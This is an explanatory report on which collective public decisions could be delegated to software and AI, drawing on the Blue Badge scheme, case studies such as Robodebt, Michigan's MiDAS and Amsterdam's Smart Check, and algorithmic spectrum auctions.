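# Which Collective Decisions Could Be Delegated to AI and Which Should Stay Human

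## What does it mean to hand a collective decision to a machine?

A collective decision is one that someone makes in the name of a group and that binds the group's members, including those who disagree with it. Court judgments, tax rates and rulings on benefit claims are examples. The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses much the same definition. For states, *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), describes governing authority as also including the power to carry out such decisions with resources taken from the members and, in the last resort, to enforce them by coercion.

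Large government departments began to use computers in the 1950s, and by 2020 about 45 percent of the US federal agencies in one study had experimented with AI or related tools, according to Helen Margetts's *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (2022). Margetts explains that a company can cause offence by targeting its customers in a biased way, but a biased government decision about a prison sentence or a benefit claim does far more harm, and people rightly expect to know how officials reached it.

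To delegate a decision is to give a person or system the power to make it, while keeping the power to set the terms and take it back. Political scientists call the giver the principal and the receiver the agent. The usual example is a legislature that lets an expert agency make policy, because the agency knows more about the subject and can fit the policy to the facts. In *Representation or abdication?*, Lupia and McCubbins (2000) assume that modern democracy needs delegation. They identify two persistent problems: the agent may want something different from the principal, and the principal may know too little about the agent to notice. They argue that institutions can help delegation succeed, rejecting many scholars' conclusion that these problems turn it into abdication.

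Both problems arise again when the agent is a machine. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to handle them. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it hands over questions of major significance. Agencies must state their true reasons, and courts can check that they did so and that they considered the whole record, even when judges cannot tell whether the result was right. Caputo offers these as preliminary lessons for using AI to regulate AI, but they rest on a more widely applicable idea, that a principal who understands less than the agent can still control the agent's purpose and procedure.

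### Five powers inside one decision

"Delegating a decision" is ambiguous because a public decision involves five powers: setting the objective, writing the rule, applying it to cases, reviewing the results, and revoking the arrangement. England's parking permit for disabled people, the Blue Badge, involves all five. People and organisations held 3.07 million of these badges at the end of March 2025, according to the government's *Blue Badge scheme statistics* (2026).

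The objective of the Blue Badge scheme is a matter of policy. According to the Department for Transport's *Research to assess Blue Badge eligibility for people with non-physical disabilities*, the scheme exists to help disabled people keep their independence by parking as close as possible to their destination. The government believes the scheme should not discriminate in principle between physical and non-physical disabilities, a point that no measurement could have settled.

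Ministers turn the objective into a rule by regulation. Under *The Disabled Persons (Badges for Motor Vehicles) (England) Regulations 2000* (2000), as amended, an applicant qualifies automatically with at least 8 points for "moving around" in the assessment for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Others can still qualify if an expert assessor certifies an enduring and substantial disability that causes, for example, "very considerable difficulty whilst walking". In August 2019 ministers widened the criteria to include more people with non-visible disabilities, and in the year to March 2025 councils issued 55,000 badges on that ground.

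Councils apply the rule. Of the 1.27 million badges they issued that year, 42 percent went to people who qualified without further assessment and 58 percent to people who needed one.

A refused applicant can ask the council to look again. Leicestershire County Council's *Blue Badge applications frequently asked questions* (2026) lists 289 appeals and 39 overturned decisions for 2024, and 157 appeals and 60 overturned decisions for 2025. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many wrongly refused people never appealed. Applicants can also complain to an ombudsman outside the council. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Surrey County Council (25 005 335)* (2026) found Surrey at fault in deciding a disabled child's application and appeal, and the council agreed to make a fresh decision. Review can cover a whole scheme too, as in the Department for Transport's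 *Review of eligibility criteria for the Blue Badge scheme*.

Revoking the delegation means changing or ending the arrangement itself. Ministers can amend the regulations, and Parliament can amend the 1970 Act they are based on and give the councils' job to someone else. A council may also take back a single badge after a conviction for misuse, but in doing so it is only applying the existing rule.

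| Power | Who holds it for the Blue Badge | What handing it to software would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Parliament and ministers | A system chooses whom the scheme should help and how much their needs count against those of other drivers |
| Writing the rule | Ministers | A system picks the cut-off, 8 points or 7, that best serves an objective ministers have set |
| Applying the rule | Councils and expert assessors | A system grants or refuses each application |
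| Reviewing the results | Councils, the ombudsman, the department | A system rechecks refusals or searches them for patterns of error |
| Revoking the arrangement | Parliament and ministers | A system determines when to suspend or replace the automated process |

A council that bought software to process applications would intend to hand over only the third of these rows. It could easily hand over some of the second as well, because whoever writes the code has to define "very considerable difficulty" more exactly than the ministers did.

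### Discretion

That vague phrase gives officials discretion, which lets them choose where the rules do not settle the answer. Rule-makers allow this because they cannot foresee every case. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Peterborough City Council (25 011 596)* concerns Mr M, who frequently and urgently needs a toilet. He said the council had given him a badge for about 20 years so that he could stop near one. He applied to renew it in June 2025, and the council initially refused. The regulations do not mention his difficulty, which has little to do with how far he can walk, so someone has to judge whether their wording covers it.

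The national guidance calls for this kind of judgment throughout. According to the extracts that make up Gloucestershire County Council's *Appendix 2*, councils should consider whether an applicant's ways of coping already work and how much time they take, and should not count staying at home as coping. Each council chooses an approach to assessment that it believes complies with the law and suits its circumstances.

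Such freedom can lead to inconsistent decisions. The Department for Transport found that councils did not always understand the regulations or apply them consistently, so two people with the same condition could get different answers in different counties. A fixed rule removes that variation, though it may only move the judgment elsewhere. A council clerk who checks for 8 points exercises almost no discretion, because a benefits assessor has already judged how well the applicant gets about. Software can move the judgment further, to the people who design the system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws on Bovens and Zouridis's account of this shift from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which designers write into code decisions that individual officials once made case by case.

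### Four kinds of system

How much discretion moves, and to whom, depends on the technology. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems into five classes by what each makes possible for officials and citizens. For questions of delegation, sorting them by what their designers fix in advance is more useful and gives four kinds: coded rules, statistical predictors, optimisers, and language models or agents.

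With coded rules, programmers write out every step from the facts of a case to its result. The benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way. Rystrøm and colleagues note that these platforms' failures typically came from rules coded wrongly or from software that distorted policy. The Blue Badge rules would be easy to code wrongly. The guidance reprinted in Gloucestershire County Council's *Appendix 1* gives automatic entitlement to a person who scores 10 points for "planning and following journeys" because any journey would cause overwhelming psychological distress. A person who scores 12 points for the same activity under a different description is not automatically entitled and needs further assessment. If a programmer coded the rule as "at least 10 points", the software would issue badges on a ground that is not in the law.

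Statistical predictors take their rule from past records. Designers choose the outcome to predict, the data and the type of model, and a fitting procedure computes how much each factor counts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can read that model's coefficients to see what raises a score, whereas they have to test a deep neural network's behaviour from outside. A predictor for the Blue Badge might estimate the chance that an expert assessor would certify an applicant. It would reproduce the habits of past assessors, including any inconsistency among them, and someone would still have to choose how high a chance is enough.

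An optimiser computes an allocation for many people at once. Suppose a council wants to place 200 disabled parking bays across a town. Let x stand for a possible placement, d_i(x) for the distance badge holder i would walk under it, and w_i for the weight the council gives to that person's walking. The optimiser searches for the placement that minimises the sum of w_i × d_i(x) over all holders, using no more than 200 bays. The designers fix the weights, the distance measure and the limit, and the optimiser computes the placement from them. If every weight equals 1, a metre of walking counts the same for everyone. Doubling the weight for people who walk in severe pain moves bays closer to them and further from others. The weights are therefore part of the objective, even when they look like a technical setting.

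Language models and agents are the systems whose decisions are least specified in advance. Their designers fix the training, the instructions and the tools, but nobody specifies how the system will read a particular applicant's letter. They can therefore be used on free text and in unforeseen circumstances, where the other kinds of system can't be used and where officials have the most discretion. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with local regulations, wrongly told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agents also take a series of actions. Estonia, for example, is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot so that it can query the state's databases itself. Caputo hopes that requiring AI systems to give reasons, together with tools for inspecting their workings, could make them easier to hold to account than human agencies. But Rystrøm and colleagues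 point out that a language model's explanation may be fluent and persuasive without reflecting the basis of its output. A duty to give reasons therefore does little for accountability until someone can check the reasons against the process that produced the output.

### Full automation and decision support

Any of these systems can be used for full automation, in which its output takes effect without a person deciding the case, or for decision support, in which it scores, drafts or recommends and a person decides. American courts use COMPAS for decision support. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and the judge considers the rating in sentencing. How far the judge is still the one deciding is a separate, empirical question.

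A public body can combine the two arrangements within one scheme. An applicant who scores fewer than 8 points can still get the badge, because the council can consider the case under the other criteria. A council could automate every approval that rests on points alone and leave every refusal to a person. The software's mistakes would then mostly be badges granted wrongly, and an official would look at each case before refusing it.

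Automation could also change who gets a badge even if the eligibility rule stays the same. In March 2025, about 3.22 million people in England were entitled to a badge without further assessment, but only 37 percent of them held one. Some of the others may not need a parking permit, but a system that used benefit records to offer badges unprompted would reach eligible people who don't apply. Whether to build the system that way is a policy decision.

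### Legitimacy and accuracy

A decision is accurate if it meets the standard that applies to it, but accuracy does not confer legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions. A stranger who judged every applicant's mobility perfectly could not issue a Blue Badge. A council can, even though it makes mistakes, and its refusals stand until someone overturns them. Accuracy also does not show that the standard is right. A council that applied the 2018 criteria perfectly would have refused some people who qualified under the 2019 criteria.

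Scharpf holds that arguments for legitimacy must show that people have a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when those decisions go against their own preferences. He finds two sources of this duty in democratic thought.

A decision has input legitimacy when it comes from the authentic preferences of the people it binds. They have reason to comply because the laws are their own rather than imposed on them by someone else.

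A decision has output legitimacy when its results serve the common interest of the people it binds. They have reason to comply because government can deal with problems they cannot solve individually, through markets, or by voluntary cooperation.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the governing process in the "black box" between input and output. This includes whether decision-makers are accountable and whether their procedures are transparent, inclusive and open.

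All three have a place in the Blue Badge scheme. Voters elect the government that sets the criteria, the badges make daily life easier for the people who need them, and a council that refuses an application must state its grounds. More accurate software would improve the results, and clearer explanations would improve the process, but neither would give voters a say in the criteria. That matters because the three sources cannot always substitute for one another. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) explains that scholars often assume good results can offset weak participation, or the reverse. Good procedure, by contrast, cannot make up for poor results or weak participation, although bad procedure can discredit results and participation that are otherwise good.

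The best argument for letting a capable machine decide rests on the results it produces, and writers disagree about how much delegation that argument justifies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) holds that trade-offs between values need a democratic legitimation that no technical system can supply, yet it also expects that systems truly aligned with the public good would need less oversight. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) sets out a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that an accountable human must make, whatever the technology can do.

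The practical question is which of the five powers a public body can hand over, for which decisions, and on what conditions. The answer depends partly on the decision: whether people can recognise a mistake in time, whether they can undo it, and whether the person affected can get the decision changed. It also depends on whether producing good results can ever give a machine the right to decide.

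## What has happened when public offices let software decide?

Most parents of a child born in Norway receive child benefit without applying. The population register records the birth, software checks the remaining conditions against data the state already holds, and payments begin. Income tax works similarly. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person, the tax administration fills in the return from those reports, and a wage earner who agrees with it doesn't have to do anything.

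A yearly income tax depends on a year's wages, which is the figure employers report. Taxpayers can see and correct the return before the tax becomes final. Parents whom the child benefit software misses can still apply the usual way. The systems behind the best-known failures in other countries lacked one or more of these features.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services also used employers' reports of yearly pay, but it used them to check income support that depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the department spread a person's pay for the tax year evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared for each one. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that the declaration was right. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for repayment,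 as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims income support for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares that she earned nothing in them, so she owes nothing. But dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, then on the averaged figures the department overpaid her by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, takes the false debt to A$6,435.

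She might escape if her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the department often averaged over whatever period the employer gave. People with irregular shifts would not escape even with exact dates. According to an expert's account in The Conversation of a report for the later inquiry, students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

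Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged income. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's pay had been regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Compliance officers also examined each file and asked employers for information. Robodebt made averaging automatic whenever a recipient did not supply an acceptable explanation, and moved the process online to keep staff out of it as far as possible. The passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* show that the planned savings depended on this.

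The change reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to document their earnings from as long as five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the records. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out that many people could not contest their debts, because they no longer had the payslips. They also quote the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying recipients during the online phase.

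The department had good reason to know that the method did not work. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department. A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised the same year that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal and, in the version that went to ministers in March 2015, promised no change in how the department assessed income. A pilot suggested that about 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts.

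Outside checks failed as well. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison. A tribunal had already ruled on 8 March 2017 that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept raising debts against other people in the same way, so the ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

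The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, while a transcript of remarks by the minister Bill Shorten puts the figures at A$1.76 billion and 526,000. The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It paid about A$112 million more in 2022 to settle a class action, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share that sum.

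The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. The scheme also cost more than it saved, by A$565 million according to Murray and colleagues.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraudulent claims and impose penalties. The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided by itself and concluded that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

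That figure describes only the fully automated cases. Staff played some part in roughly 28,000 others. The State of Michigan (2017) announced that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent. The lower rate suggests that staff caught some of the computer's errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff still let through many false accusations, partly because they used the same method as the computer. In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's quarterly wages. As in Australia, averaging could make someone who worked for part of the period appear to have earned money while unemployed.

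Missing data made the problem worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the new system. As a result, the agency often accused people without having all the information it needed. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had followed automatically.

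People had a right of appeal but many could not use it, so the appeal rate would have been a very poor measure of the system's accuracy. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency failed to properly notify those it accused, so they missed the deadline. The agency meanwhile took money from their wages and tax refunds. In a final review, it examined more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and said it was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

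Compensation beyond the refunds reached far fewer people. About 3,000 plaintiffs shared a $20 million settlement, which a court finally approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The Michigan Supreme Court had limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the state's settlement announcement (State of Michigan, 2022).

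### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, automated checks stopped people from getting a benefit, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS took back money people had already received. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, a group it estimated at 18.3 million. The grant is worth R370 a month, about US$23. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the automated verdict final.

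The software searched government databases for other sources of support and checked applicants' bank accounts for income. One test was whether any money had come into the account, so a loan from a friend or money held for a relative would count as income. Accurate bank records could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about an applicant's earnings. Refused applicants could appeal only online, which made errors hardest to correct for the people who had the most trouble using the system.

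The number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. The fall does not show how many refusals were wrong, because some people may never have applied once applications were online only, and others may have found work. But in January 2025 the High Court accepted the claimants' argument that the procedure irrationally and unfairly denied assistance to people entitled to it. The court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for August 2026.

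### Risk scores in the Netherlands

All three of those systems applied rules that officials had written. The Dutch authorities also used risk scores, which flag people for investigation but don't determine whether they did anything wrong. In the national childcare benefits scandal, the government used an algorithm to profile possible fraudsters. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many fell into debt, and the entire government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

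The risk profiles influenced whom officials suspected, but the severity of the punishment came from the tax authority's reading of the law, which required parents to repay a whole year's allowance for small errors or missing documents. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. With an unbiased algorithm, the tax authority would have made the same ruinous demands of a different set of families.

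Amsterdam tried to learn from this when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than caseworkers showed. They left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It computed a score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and sent anyone above 0.56 to an investigator. The city consulted outside experts and later disclosed the code to journalists.

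Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the first version of the model. The table below converts these rates into numbers of people per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
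| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Did not merit investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first and last of these percentages, and against Dutch applicants on the middle one. No adjustment could have removed all the differences, because the two groups did not merit investigation equally often. An innocent applicant's chance of being flagged is the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags, divided by the share that does not merit investigation. In these data, about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others merited investigation. If the city had brought the share wrongly flagged to 15 percent of each group,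 an innocent Dutch applicant would still have faced a 28 percent chance of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37 percent chance. The 47 and 60 percent figures are also open to doubt, since they rest on city staff's judgements about which cases deserved investigation.

Amsterdam chose to equalise s, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. In training the model, its data scientists gave past cases of justified suspicion less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for unjustified suspicion. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised that the model would treat groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and be better than staff at finding cases.

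The Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, had wanted the city to stop earlier. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and in 2023 ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, and was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

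Part of the problem was that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias had reversed. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot, although the project manager had wanted another year of testing. A city research page, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the decision to political concerns. That account is hard to reconcile with the figures Lighthouse Reports obtained from the city.

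Stopping the model did not end the bias, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's own tests. The city had at least compared the model with the people it would replace, which few public bodies do. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Governments have also begun to buy AI for decisions that need more judgement than an income check. In 2024 Nevada approved a contract with Google for a language model that would read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a ruling to a human referee. A much larger experiment, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on 1 January 2026 in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. It will run in six states until the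 end of 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for treatment without requiring approval beforehand. Under Medicare's WISeR program, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington seek approval for selected procedures. Private technology companies use AI to review the requests and issue the initial decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must sign any formal refusal, but not an approval. Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* explains that a doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but the same companies then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

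This is close to the Blue Badge arrangement in which software grants the clear cases and leaves refusals to an official. The protection from the clinician's signature depends on how carefully the clinician looks at the case, and the companies that review the requests have a financial interest in the decision. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, bases their payment for a refused claim on the money the refusal saved. It pays only if the claim failed Medicare's criteria, and adjusts the amount for the company's accuracy and speed. Those conditions should discourage careless refusals if CMS can detect them.

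Appeals are a weaker way to detect mistakes than patients and doctors might expect. According to DLA Piper (2026), a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment before anyone will hear an argument that Medicare should cover it. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no appeal and so no record of a mistake.

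Early results from Texas show that about 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after review, so about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first passed later. Some of those may have lacked documents at the start, so the figures do not give an error rate for the AI, but they show that the first answer was often not the right final one. Hospitals have told Congress that patients are waiting longer for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. RISE's *New report* says that doctors interviewed about the pilot also described elderly patients making extra visits just to strengthen their paperwork. No published result yet shows whether the care that WISeR refused was wasteful. A bill in Congress would ban the scheme, and Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal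 Following GAO Determination* reports that a finding by Congress's auditors has opened another route to repeal.

### The machine or the policy

Each of these cases mixes technical faults with choices that people made about the rules, the evidence and the means of appeal.

| Case | Faults in the software or data | Faults in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Some income counted twice | Unlawful averaging; burden of proof on recipients; staff removed; tribunal ruling ignored |
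| MiDAS | Faulty import left records incomplete | Averaged wages; automatic fines; no human check; poor notice of appeal rights |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk profiles singled out migrant families | Full repayment for small mistakes |
| South Africa's relief grant | Bank checks could not tell loans from earnings | Deposits treated as income; applications and appeals only online |
| Smart Check | Bias reversed in use; no gain in accuracy | Past suspicion used as the standard of truth |
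| WISeR | Accuracy not yet known | Vendors paid from savings; appeal only after treatment |

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the failure in Robodebt was human, because people misjudged what the machine could do. That is largely right. Robodebt was the most damaging of the six systems, yet it used simple arithmetic, and a clerk told to divide yearly pay by 26 would have produced the same false debts. Smart Check is the only one of the six in which the model's performance was clearly the main problem, and it did comparatively little harm because the city measured the results and an elected official could stop it.

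Although the debts were false because of the policy, automation is much of the reason there were so many. Clerks could not have produced them so quickly. Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year of income. Under the scheme, it set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, roughly 14 times as many per year of income. Automation made accusing someone faster, but disproving the accusation was as slow as before, and that work fell on the person accused. Automation also removed the people most likely to notice errors. One Centrelink worker complained that staff were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the recipient had already provided.

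The pursuit of savings made the errors harder to see. Australian officials judged Robodebt by the number of reviews it completed and the money it saved, so a false debt counted as much as a real one. In Michigan, the share of jobless residents receiving benefits fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019, after the state had tightened eligibility and introduced MiDAS. Steve Gray, who exposed the system's faults and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that such a low rate "was baked into the system". Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about these structural causes.

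The reforms are incomplete. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear path to review, publishing the rules and algorithms, and setting up a body to audit them. Yet an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an Australian assessment programme in which a person enters the data but cannot change the result, and says that the disability insurance agency plans a similar system for support packages. A reviewer, even at the tribunal, could only order a new assessment by the same software, which would repeat any fault in the formula.

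Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. Such a system could use much of the same data. Officials would judge it by how many eligible people it reached, and a person it picked out by mistake would usually receive an unnecessary letter.

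## Why can auctions and electricity markets run on algorithms?

Governments use auctions to decide who may use a radio frequency, and grid operators use them to decide which power plants will run the next day. Participants in an auction supply the number the software needs, and under the right rules they gain nothing by misstating it. Robodebt's software instead inferred people's earnings from records that employers kept for another purpose.

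Assigning radio frequencies and choosing which power plants run are both collective decisions. Two transmitters on one frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may use it, and everyone else must stay off. A power grid must produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment, so someone has to choose which plants run. That choice also sets a price for people who took no part in it. PJM, for example, operates the grid in an area with more than 67 million people, covering all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C.

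### Why honest bidding can pay

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 5 to Cara, and they bid those amounts. Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If she had bid 8 or 15, she would still have paid 7, because Ben's bid sets her price. If she had bid 6, she would have lost the licence and the gain. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him.

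The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let v be the licence's value to a bidder and p the highest bid from anyone else. Winning brings a gain of v − p, so the bidder wants to win when v is greater than p and lose when it is smaller. Bidding exactly v achieves both. Bidding more can only add wins that cost more than the licence is worth, and bidding less can only forfeit profitable ones.

Economists call an auction strategy-proof if honest bidding does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do. Bidders then don't need to guess what their rivals will bid, and the auctioneer learns what the licence is worth to each of them. The argument assumes that bidders know their own values and make no side deals.

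### The incentive auction

In 2012 Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to buy frequencies back from television stations and sell them to mobile phone companies. The auction ran from 29 March 2016 to April 2017, according to Microwave Journal. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2019) explains how the FCC bought the frequencies. Both economists had advised it on the design of the purchase.

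The FCC offered each station a price for giving up its frequency and lowered the offers in rounds. Whenever its offer fell, a station could leave the auction and stay on air. It kept its licence but might have to change channels, for example from 51 to 41, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Before lowering a station's offer, the software therefore had to find a channel for it alongside all the stations already staying on air.

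Suppose three neighbouring stations would interfere with one another and only one channel is left. Their licences are worth $3 million, $5 million and $8 million to their owners. The FCC offers each owner $10 million and lowers the three offers together. When the offers drop below $8 million, the third owner leaves the auction and their station takes the channel. The software can't find room for either of the other stations, so the offers to their owners stop falling and each of the two receives about $8 million. The third owner's value sets the price for the other two, as a rival's value does in the second-price auction.

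An owner should accept as long as the offer exceeds the value of the licence, and leave once it doesn't. Milgrom and Segal show that this is the best strategy even for an owner who doesn't understand the pricing formula or trust the FCC to follow it. The owner needs to know only that offers never rise and that they can leave whenever their offer falls. This simplicity mattered because the FCC needed hundreds of small broadcasters to take part, and few of them would hire expensive consultants. In laboratory experiments, people often misstate what an item is worth to them in sealed second-price auctions, but they bid honestly when the price rises step by step and they only have to decide when to stop.

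Finding the channels was the hard part. The 2,990 American and Canadian stations were subject to more than a million constraints, most of which barred a pair of nearby stations from using the same or adjacent channels. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly. But a computer can easily check a proposed assignment by comparing it with the list of constraints.

The auction needed about 75,000 of these searches. In simulations, the FCC's solver completed more than 99 percent of them within two seconds. If the solver ran out of time, the auction treated the station as unable to fit and stopped lowering its offer. A failed search could make the FCC pay too much, but it could not leave a station without a channel. Still, *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found that a poor solver could make the auction significantly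 more expensive and less efficient.

The Vickrey auction, the standard extension of the second-price rule to many items, would have been impractical. It computes each price as the difference between two totals, and calculating each total requires finding the best possible assignment. With 2,000 stations, a 1 percent error in one total would change a single station's price by the value of 20 average stations.

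In the other half of the auction, mobile companies bid for the cleared frequencies. Their payments had to cover the cost of buying out the stations, along with certain other expenses and targets. The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz, or 21 channels, but had to cut the target three times, eventually to 84 megahertz, before the revenue was sufficient. It paid broadcasters about $10.1 billion and raised about $19.8 billion, and 175 stations went off air. Congress also allocated $2.75 billion for costs such as moving stations to new channels, and the FCC (2026) has returned an unused $881 million.

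Milgrom and Segal tested the design on 202 stations in and around New York. On average, the stations it bought out were worth 5 percent more to their owners than those the best possible solution would have bought out. But it paid broadcasters 24 percent less than a Vickrey auction would have, and took 1.5 hours of processor time instead of more than 90 days.

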